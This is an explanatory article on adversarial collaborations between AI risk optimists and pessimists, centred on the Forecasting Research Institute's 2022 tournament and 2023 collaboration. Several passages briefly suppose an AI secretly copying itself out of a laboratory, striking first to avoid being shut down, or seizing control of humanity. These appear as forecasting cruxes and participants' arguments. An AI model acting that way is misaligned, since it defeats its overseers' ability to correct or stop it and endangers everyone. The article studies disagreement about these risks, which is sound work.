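# Adversarial collaborations and common-ground exercises between AI risk optimists and pessimists

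## What an adversarial collaboration is and which camps took part

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some put the probability of this happening by 2100 above 10%, while others put it well below 1%. They argue mostly in essays, interviews and online posts, where each side can choose which of the other's claims to answer and nobody has to say what would prove them wrong. Since 2022, a few groups of researchers and writers have tried more structured ways of disagreeing. The strictest is the adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design and carry out together, agreeing beforehand what evidence would change each side's mind.

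Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in the summer of 2022. Experts on those threats and generalist forecasters disagreed widely. The researchers followed it in April and May 2023 with a collaboration on AI alone, which *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises. Other opponents have debated in pairs, and two of them made a wager. In November 2025, the teams behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society at roughly the pace of electricity or the internet, published a joint statement. Only some of these exercises are adversarial collaborations in the strict sense. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have used the method long enough to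 have some idea of what it yields.

### Kahneman's proposal

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, coined the phrase "adversarial collaboration" around the turn of the century, according to *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022). Scientists usually argue by publishing a critique, then a reply, then a rejoinder. Kahneman thought this nearly useless, partly because critics tend to attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other view. He wanted "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research".

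In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman described his own first try at the method, decades earlier, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fit her theory. When she designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did the same, an effect he called the "15 IQ point benefit".

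His explanation was that before a result is known, people reason forwards from their theory to its consequences. The extra assumption that would rescue the theory is hard to find that way, so they provisionally accept that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier. So in any exercise where people say in advance what would change their minds, they may answer honestly and still not change them when the evidence arrives.

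*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) included the first published protocol for adversarial collaboration and applied it to a dispute about the Linda problem. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and most of them judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". This is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked for frequencies (of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?) and worded the question so that nobody could read "and" as joining two separate groups. Kahneman expected it to survive one of Hertwig's two preferred wordings, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

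In the first experiment, separate groups of students estimated on average 24.6 bank tellers per 100 and 40.2 people who fitted Hertwig's wording. As Kahneman had predicted, the error appeared with that phrase, but it also appeared with a second phrase where both men had expected it to vanish. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated filler item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman proposed adding several fillers and a ranking task, and the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Each man's view held under the conditions he had proposed, and neither changed his interpretation. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a 2021 repeat with a mixed outcome. The Linda error appeared, and the repeat did not support Hertwig's explanation that ambiguous wording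 caused it.

Under the protocol that Mellers and colleagues drew from this, the participants name results that would change their minds "at least to some extent". They also say beforehand how they would interpret an unwelcome outcome, which the arbiter records. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side gets a further experiment. They write one article together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Mellers and colleagues presented this approach as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later they reported that Edwin Locke had told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar before.

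In an interview with Big Think, Kahneman described a looser version without experiments, in which opponents write a joint article, first settling what they agree on and then what they disagree on. The 2025 joint statement on AI is much closer to this than to the 2001 protocol.

### Tetlock's version

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting and a co-author of FRI's 2023 study, came to adversarial collaboration through a more political dispute. He and Gregory Mitchell reviewed the evidence on whether unconscious prejudice causes discrimination at work. In *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems*, they blamed the stalemate between the camps on two gaps. The camps had no shared standard of evidence, so either could dismiss an unwelcome study as the wrong kind of evidence. They also had no shared standard of proof. One side feared wrongly clearing an employer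 that discriminated and the other feared wrongly convicting an innocent one, so two people with the same facts could still want different policies.

Their remedy has four steps. The camps first reflect on how the debate has been going. They then identify the pivotal factual points on which they agree, or agree to disagree. Next, they specify research designs on which each side can place bets. Finally, they commit to thresholds for how large or small an effect would have to be to change their assessment of the psychology and their stand on policy.

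Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist who later founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project with Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, added a stage before the bets. In slides that the American Society for Nutrition (2022) put online, she advises choosing the adversary carefully, bringing in a moderator both sides trust, and defining the disagreement and the competing perspectives until everyone accepts the definitions. In practice, each camp has to restate the other's view in a form the other accepts. Only after that do the parties agree on methods and preregister them, meaning they publicly file their plans before collecting data. Clark told Berger that everyone must also agree that some possible finding would lead them to "at least slightly modify" their view.

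Preregistration and open data limit how far researchers can bend their results, but Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argued in *Keep your enemies close* that scholars can still pick definitions that shield a favourite theory from rejection. An opponent on the team is likely to object to such definitions.

In his interview with Berger, Tetlock doubted that the method would work where policy stakes are high and the parties have ties to political constituencies. If each side fears a different kind of mistake, he said, the difference is moral, and he did not know how to get past it. The dispute over AI risk looks much like this, since someone who fears extinction and someone who fears needless restrictions on a useful technology will want different amounts of proof before acting. Unlike in the Linda dispute, nobody can run the experiment, so the collaborators have to rely on forecasts and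 on earlier events that might bear on them.

### Results outside AI

Adversarial collaborations are still rare, and there is little evidence about how they turn out. The best evidence is in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, for which Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted all 87 participants they could identify from 18 projects. They received replies from 29 people, who had worked on 13 of the projects. Most reported little or no personal conflict. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and 27 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, and hardly any project produced a clear winner.

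Isch and colleagues also asked whether either party had shifted their beliefs. About 34% of the answers amounted to yes, 24% to no, and 41% to "it's complicated". The 34% doesn't show how many respondents changed their own minds, because the question also covered their opponents. Most scholars who reported a change said that both sides had moved equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, and none thought the results had favoured the other side. Perhaps the evidence was balanced across the projects (one arbiter who had overseen several said that both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand), but Kahneman's 15 points would also produce this pattern.

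The sample probably also makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the results leave out people who gave up. Participants also judged their own work and open-mindedness, and there was no record of what they had believed at the start.

In a completed adversarial collaboration, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together scholars with three views on political rigidity: that conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, that no such difference exists, and that extremists on both sides are the rigid ones. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded any that even one adversary thought flawed. The only one left was how far people shift their beliefs when they read evidence. In two studies,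 a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read evidence for each claim, and rated it again. A moderator who had not helped design the studies ran the analysis.

The differences were tiny. On a scale of change from −100 to 100, each standard deviation increase in self-rated conservatism was associated with 0.63 to 1.04 points less movement towards the evidence. The same increase in extremism was associated with 1.03 to 1.53 points less. The whole team accepted the size and direction of these effects. They also agreed that someone who thinks conservatives are more rigid could read the results as reasonably strong support because the direction was fairly consistent, and that someone who thinks liberals and conservatives are equally rigid could do the same because the effects were close to zero.

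Bowes and colleagues chose not to set in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, because they considered any cut-off arbitrary and earlier research offered no suitable benchmark. But setting one is the last step in Tetlock and Mitchell's scheme, and Tetlock was on the team. A threshold set in advance would probably have made one of the two readings harder to defend. The older dispute about prejudice has also led to an adversarial collaboration, on racial attitudes and discrimination. Tetlock's publication list (2025) gives it as in press, with Mitchell as a co-author, about sixteen years after Tetlock and Mitchell's review.

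### The camps in the AI dispute

One camp, roughly, thinks that AI systems may come to outperform people at most kinds of work, including AI research, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee their alignment. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with the values and intentions of the people it serves. On this view, a badly aligned system more capable than its makers might seize control or kill everyone. The other camp doubts at least one step in this argument. Its members may think that such systems are a long way off, that firms and governments will hand over power slowly enough to notice and correct mistakes, or that a badly aligned system would do only ordinary damage.

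In FRI's exercises many of the doubters were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The best-known tournament was run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, with questions on matters such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the team's best way of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Few experts on AI risk have a comparable record. But the tournament could only score questions that resolved while it ran, and the two camps dispute how much forecasting skill helps with an unprecedented event decades away.

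"Optimist" and "pessimist" are imprecise names for the camps, since someone who expects AI to disappoint may also put the risk low. Part of the disagreement is about timing. After an interview with FRI's Ezra Karger, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The 2023 study sorted people by their forecasts for this century, but its groups also differed by profession. The "concerned" group was made up of subject specialists and the "skeptical" group mainly of superforecasters, so differences between them may reflect training as much as argument.

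Much of the work in such an exercise goes into finding cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, would raise it to 14% on learning that an AI system had secretly copied itself out of a laboratory by 2030, and would lower it to 4% on learning that none had. That question is a crux for her. If she would stay at 5% either way, it isn't, however alarming the event might be. (The numbers are invented, but they have to fit together: she must think the event about 10% likely, or her 5% would not be the average of the two answers.)

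### Four things an exercise can produce

An exercise of this kind can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep four results apart.

- Understanding of the other side. Each camp can state the other's position in terms its holders accept, and knows where the two part ways. Kahneman spent six or seven years on a paper with Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, and they agreed on three conditions for trusting it. Their basic beliefs still differed at the end.
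- Agreement on near-term facts, such as what present AI systems can do or what will probably happen in the next few years. The rigidity study achieved the equivalent, since everyone accepted the numbers.
- Agreement on what to do. This need not wait for agreement about the risk. Someone at 0.5% and someone at 20% may both want AI companies to report serious accidents. It can also fail when the facts are common ground, as Tetlock and Mitchell warned, if the camps demand different amounts of proof.
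- A changed conclusion, where a person ends with a noticeably different answer to the question that divided the camps in the first place. In the AI dispute that is usually the probability of catastrophe.

The last is the hardest to get, judging by the psychologists' experience, and the easiest to misremember. Isch and colleagues recommended that future studies survey participants before and after a collaboration, because their own evidence relied on recollection. FRI had already collected forecasts at both points in its work on AI risk.

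## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, was FRI's first attempt to have the two camps debate under set rules. The organisers paid 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, to forecast threats to humanity and to persuade one another. Participants forecast before the discussions began and could revise until the end of October, so FRI could see whose forecasts had changed. The tournament was not an adversarial collaboration, because the organisers wrote the questions themselves and participants did not have to say beforehand what would change their minds.

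Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 worked on long-run risks in general, and the rest specialized in biological, nuclear or climate risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the people they spent time with before the tournament.

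### Stages and payment

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people learn from their mistakes and win prizes as questions resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good early signs of the distant outcome are hard to find. Most people who make forecasts for 2100 won't live to see the outcome, and no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

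FRI therefore paid for accuracy in two ways. For questions about events up to 2030, it used a standard scoring rule that rewards people for stating the probability they really believe. Under the best-known rule of this type, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she forecasts 70% and 0.25 if she forecasts 90%.

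For later dates, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters, and the closest predictions scored best. The hope was that the surest way to predict a careful group's answer would be to work out the right one. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the scoring left out people the participant had interacted with. He still worried that it rewarded groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words.

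The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, called rationales, and tested bonuses for people who both persuaded others and accurately predicted those others' forecasts.

Participants began alone and then worked in teams. Experts and superforecasters met only later, and by then, one participant recalled, they had been at it for months. Towards the end each team wrote wikis setting out its arguments and read those of other teams. McCluskey counted 59 questions, of which each person had to work on at least 15. (FRI later gave the total as 172, probably because many questions covered several dates.)

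### The AI forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reported the median forecasts of risk from AI among 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
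| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. People who gave high figures for one threat tended to give high figures for the others, so the disagreement may partly reflect different general views of how fragile the world is.

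The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe this century (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). The two groups nearly agreed on where to direct new resources. When FRI asked how they would split an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

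Superforecasters' doubts that powerful AI would arrive seem to explain only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered, and the second question, which assumed AGI, asked about extinction from any cause.

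In the teams' rationales, participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would have little reason to use the resources needed to hunt them down, and humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that an AI system might improve itself until it had means that humans lack, might strike first to avoid being shut down, and would need to succeed only once.

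The exact percentages may depend on how the question was asked. FRI also surveyed the public, and estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million when it asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among participants, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be bigger than the gap between 3% and 0.38%. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, conceded in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

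### Why so few minds changed

FRI reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives for persuading others. McCluskey noticed some convergence on AI risk between the AI experts and the superforecasters. Since the superforecasters grew more sceptical during the discussions, the experts must have lowered their estimates by more.

When the experts did change a forecast substantially, they may well have moved in the wrong direction. During the persuasion stages, they cut their forecast of the computing cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million. By July 2023, McCluskey was already citing an estimate of up to $150 million for a single coming model from the AI company Anthropic. His own forecast for 2030 was $12 billion.

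In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for why the participants' disagreement persisted. Ideal reasoners who spend four months sharing evidence should move towards each other, but people may not if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think and know that they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues noted that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these proponents overestimated how worried the other participants were.

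The second finding looks like a sign of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them. The first also has a more innocent explanation, since someone who believes that AI systems will look manageable until they become very capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

FRI compared the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found "surprisingly high levels of agreement". In one example McCluskey gave, the sceptics expected the largest AI experiment in 2030 to cost $100 million and the concerned expected $156 million, a small gap given how far apart they were on extinction. Most of the tournament's near-term questions were therefore not cruxes, since people who disagreed about long-run risk expected similar answers. Superforecasters and experts did disagree about when a machine would pass a demanding version of the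 Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2045.

### What the critics said

In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, considered reasons to dismiss the results. He didn't think the incentives were to blame, since most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction. He also didn't think the forecasters were incompetent, because both groups gave sensible and similar answers wherever there was good historical data, as on global warming. But he suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. The tournament had also ended just before the release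 of ChatGPT. A leaked estimate of the cost of training GPT-4, $63 million, was already above the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for 2024.

Even so, Alexander did not dismiss the results. He called the disagreement real and strong, and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%. Although he had not taken part in the tournament, his is one of the larger recorded changes of mind to come from it.

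McCluskey complained that he had noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. He thought the organisers had chosen experts for having a respectable publication in a relevant field. However, he saw only a small part of the tournament, and FRI described its expert sample as including well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. One sceptical participant, by contrast, complained that most of the people concerned about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

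McCluskey was just as critical of his own side's advocacy, including his own. Many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he had spent so long among people who disagreed that he was "unprepared to explain" why the superforecasters were wrong. His one clear success was with a man who believed that understanding causality would remain a mystery for AI. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had other, similar doubts that never came up, since the discussion covered 59 questions and left little time to find them.

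Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often changed his views in conversation but doubted he ever had in a comment thread with delayed replies, and he kept wanting to set up calls. A third participant said he waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his reasoning by the time it came. He also never felt any connection to his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. According to a reader of FRI's report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore outnumbered AI experts by about three to one on the AI extinction question, which McCluskey thought put mild peer pressure on the experts.

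These complaints shaped FRI's 2023 study, which was much smaller, dealt only with AI, and included moderated video calls between opponents. Alexander and McCluskey published their posts in July 2023, after the study had finished collecting forecasts, so the published versions can't have influenced its design. But FRI had already heard similar complaints from participants. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quoted both men when introducing the first explanation they wanted to test, that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough.

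### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), FRI gave each participant an accuracy score and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores typically spread. It compared the participants with members of the educated public and with two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

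Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat either algorithm. FRI attributed this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

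The two groups' similar overall accuracy probably conceals opposite errors. In the examples FRI gave, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, both in AI and in climate technology. This made the experts less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts' higher expectations made them more accurate on AI, where FRI reported the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

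| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

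The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest where the world's best secondary-school students try to solve six very hard problems, most of which require proofs. It was a popular test case for AI because nobody could expect a system to pass by memorising answers, and two prominent writers on AI risk had bet on it. FRI asked when an AI system would first win a gold medal. Rosenberg and colleagues reported a median answer of 2035 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts.

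AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had forecast this for 2030 and the superforecasters for 2035.

A forecaster with a median of 2035 could still think 2025 quite possible if her uncertainty was wide, so a median date alone doesn't show how surprised she should be. Both groups thought the 2025 result unlikely, but the experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress, and who treated each group's figure as a rival theory, should now favour the experts by the same ratio, which is a probability of about 79%.

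The four AI results are close to a single surprise, that language models improved much faster than expected, so a person who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the others. Multiplying the ratios for all four, which would give the experts odds of about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The true weight is somewhere between the two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

### Which group to trust about 2100

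The two groups' similar accuracy considerably weakens the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. That argument was that the superforecasters had beaten other people at forecasting, so their judgment deserved more weight than that of specialists who had perhaps talked themselves into alarm. In the experts' own fields, the superforecasters had no measurable advantage, and on AI, where the two groups disagree most, they were further off than the experts.

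This doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate is better. FRI divided participants into four bands by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so people who forecast 2024 well were about as worried about 2100 as those who forecast it badly. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is also mainly evidence about how soon AI will become powerful. It provides hardly any evidence about whether a powerful AI system would want to kill everyone or could do it.

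The reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seem to favour the sceptics. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five members. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar noted that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

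Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts either, because only AI-caused extinction would distinguish sharply between their forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the experts gave 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put this at 1% and the experts at 9%. A yes would surprise the superforecasters more than the Olympiad result did, but they have already indicated roughly how they would respond to AGI. When asked to suppose that it had arrived by 2070, they raised their median forecast for extinction only to 1%, a third of the experts' unconditional median. They might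 go higher if AGI arrived by 2030, but FRI didn't ask them that.

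## The 2023 collaboration: how it worked and how little forecasts moved

FRI's second attempt ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with eleven people from each camp. If the camps still disagreed in 2022 because of distraction and poor explanation, a small study devoted to AI should have brought them much closer.

Forecasts moved a little in the 2023 collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps yearly world output under $1 trillion, or the population under 1 million, for at least a million years. The skeptical group's median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

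### Who took part

FRI drew the skeptical group from its 2022 tournament. It looked for people who had put the chance of extinction by AI under 1% and whose reasoning and willingness to cooperate had impressed its staff or the other participants. The group had nine superforecasters and two subject specialists.

For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who were likely to put the risk above 10% and could explain their view well. It began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI risk research and paid for this study. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the people it chose had strong public records of forecasting short-run questions.

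The referrals addressed McCluskey's complaint that the 2022 tournament lacked people who really understood AI. They also let the study's funder help choose who would argue the worried side. That seems fair in a debate, where each side normally picks its own speakers, but nobody outside FRI's circle of forecasters helped choose the skeptics.

The groups were less uniform than their labels suggested. Three concerned participants started with forecasts of 10% or lower, one of them at 4%, while two skeptics started at 3% and 1.5%.

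### Eight weeks of reading, writing and calls

FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Rosenberg and colleagues don't mention any similar preparation for the concerned group on the skeptics' arguments. The collaboration therefore tested, under fairly favorable conditions, Scott Alexander's suspicion that superforecasters would worry more if they had been properly exposed to the arguments for worrying.

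Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Most of the discussion took place between calls on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

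In one forum thread, a dispute about runaway AI progress became, within a few posts, one about hiring, running costs and the supply of chips. Kim, a skeptic (all the names are aliases), doubted that progress would speed up sharply once AI systems could do AI research as well as people. Kim argued that companies such as Google could already hire many more clever people and chose not to, so more researchers at a similar price would not change much. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that skilled researchers are slow to find and train, whereas companies could run AI researchers for a small fraction of a salary. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centres take years to build. He was also 90% sure that OpenAI couldn't keep millions of copies of its GPT-4 model running constantly.

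FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. Totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours, as some people worked more than FRI paid for. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The skeptics' extra reading explains some of the difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons.

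This was a loose adversarial collaboration by the standards of the psychologists' protocol. The participants produced many of the roughly 250 candidate cruxes and suggested changes to FRI's interpretation of their disagreements. But FRI's researchers ran the study and wrote the report, so the two camps never had to agree on a text.

### The forecasts before and after

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
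|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell because the two most worried skeptics lowered their forecasts. The group's lowest starting forecast was a typing error by someone who had meant one in a million. At the end, the forecasts of the most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) were much closer to each other than to those of most of their own colleagues.

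Each group had eleven people, so its median was one person's forecast. In Rosenberg and colleagues' full, anonymous list of individual forecasts, the person at the concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the person at the skeptical group's median went from 0.1% to 0.12%. If either had kept their original forecast, that group's median would not have changed.

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only about 8% in log-odds, from 5.81 to 5.34. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The concerned median's odds were 333 times the skeptical median's at the start and 208 times at the end. The log-odds gap is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

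Log-odds measure persuasion better than percentage points do, because the same evidence should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. For example, evidence that is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't should double both groups' odds, raising the concerned median from 25% to 40% and the skeptical median from 0.1% to 0.2%. The gap between the medians would then grow by about 15 percentage points, even though both groups had updated equally.

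Measuring in percentage points also makes the skeptics' movement nearly invisible. If the median skeptic's forecast had risen tenfold to 1%, the gap would have closed by less than 4% in percentage points but by about 40% in log-odds. Percentage points are more relevant to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, though, because expected harm is proportional to probability. By that measure, the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% is a meaningful change, while the skeptics' rise is close to zero.

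Log-odds have a weakness too, because they can make a change between two tiny probabilities look large. The largest deliberate change on that scale was by a skeptic who went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, a hundredfold increase. This person had been unsure how many zeros to use, and made the last revision "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The 8% comes from the medians, so it doesn't depend on this forecast, but forecasts of 0.1% may be somewhat arbitrary too.

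The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains some, but not most, of the gap between the groups. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics, so the skeptics thought mass death considerably more likely than existential catastrophe.

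A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to the focus on extinction for a different reason. This reader roughly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than those outcomes. For someone with that view, a forecast of extinction leaves out most of the risk.

### Why the concerned group came down

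Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, just before the study began, and regulators and the public were starting to react.

One of these three made the largest cut, from 60% to 30%, because they thought the change in public awareness had made a coordinated slowdown of AI research more likely. They mentioned a public statement that most of the field's leading figures had just made. The median participant went down to 20% because the reaction had been more serious than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had barely figured in the original estimate. Together, the three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell.

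One of the other three went from 65% to 55% and credited the forum discussions and the quick forecasts FRI had asked for. These had drawn attention to futures in which an AI system takes control but doesn't kill everyone, at least not immediately. This person gave such futures a 10% chance, the same size as the drop, so they were apparently as worried about AI taking over as before.

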